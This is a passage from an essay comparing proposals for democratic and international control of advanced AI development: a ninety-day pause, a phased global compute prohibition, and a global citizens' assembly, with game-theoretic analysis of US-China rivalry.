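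The ninety-day wait would create some of the quasi-option value in the formal models, because officials could learn what a new system does before it produces a more powerful successor. Evaluators would have time to run tests, and a regulator could perhaps act on the results, but ninety days is too short for most public decisions. Ireland's citizens' assembly spent about five months on abortion, from November 2016 to April 2017, and the referendum followed more than a year later.

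Development would resume when Amodei's wait ended unless the government used its power to block training. Jefferson's argument for expiring laws suggests that voters would gain more control if development stayed suspended until a public body approved the next step. Even then, they would be deciding only about the next model. The wait would not remove a model that was already running or prepare a hospital to manage without it.

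David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that leading companies might shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. The worry is reasonable, since a rich company can pay for audits whose cost would ruin a small one. But a wait that applies only to much stronger models would slow the leaders first, and exemptions can further reduce the burden on small firms.

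Regulatory capture is also a danger when officials must decide whether to withdraw permission. Those who approved a system may not want to admit they were wrong, especially if they depend on the developer for expertise or hope to work there. The legislature could reduce this risk by paying evaluators from public funds and having renewals decided by a body other than the one that granted permission.

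### A prohibition that opens in stages

Scher and colleagues also describe how governments could phase in the worldwide prohibition they propose. The final version would ban training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and exempt smaller runs from both requirements. Several openly available models from 2025 were trained with more operations than the upper limit, so the rule would be strict from the beginning.

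Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At about 10^15 operations a second per chip, 16 chips running at full capacity would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper limit in about two years. An unmonitored group could therefore cheat on a small scale quite easily, but would need a long time to train anything above the upper limit unless it combined many sites.

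Governments could raise the limits as safety research improved, and each increase would be a small, separate authorization. People would lose little by refusing the next increase, because they would still have existing AI and nobody would yet have built superintelligence. The prohibition therefore meets the requirement of a tolerable state to return to very well. It is also much stronger on enforcement than Amodei's plan. It is weaker on the public's right to decide, since governments would negotiate the limits and most governments would have little say.

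Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would also have large drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end the US lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they expect a race to superintelligence to be much worse. Someone who thinks the danger is small would reasonably reject the agreement.

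### A citizens' assembly for the world

Rivalry between countries is the usual objection to all of these plans. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, think people misunderstand this problem, which they compare to Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, so they need trust in one another more than punishment.

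Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States and China each gain 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 3 and the other gains 0. A country then does better by holding back if it is more than two-thirds sure its rival will too, and inspection can provide that assurance. But if racing alone were worth 5, a country would do better by racing however much it trusted its rival. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the two countries would need penalties as well as assurance.

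Landemore and Tang reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of AI competition because they think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown. That may be true of ordinary AI, but it is less certain for superintelligence, because a government might believe that the first country to control it would never have to fear a rival again. The temptation to keep going could also be greater after deployment, when a country that withdrew permission would be switching off a system it relied on while its rival's kept running.

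Landemore and Tang argue that assurance needs verification and a witness whom every side trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, but if companies hire the evaluators and define the risks, a rival government has little reason to trust the results. Landemore and Tang therefore want the witness to be the citizens' assembly they propose, which would be independent of companies and governments.

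Such an assembly would give people in countries without AI companies a say that no national vote can give them. It could also meet regularly to decide whether the permission should continue, much as Rousseau wanted, though it could not switch off an AI system by itself. Its members would need protection, since people from authoritarian countries might be afraid to contradict their governments.

The effects of earlier citizens' assemblies have depended on what governments did with their advice. A global assembly of 100 people chosen by lot presented its conclusions to the 2021 UN climate conference, which had no obligation to follow them. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. The Irish government put its assembly's recommendation on abortion to a binding referendum, and voters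 changed the constitution in 2018. An assembly on superintelligence would need a commitment like Ireland's from the governments that host the data centers, covering a later vote to stop as well as the first vote to proceed.
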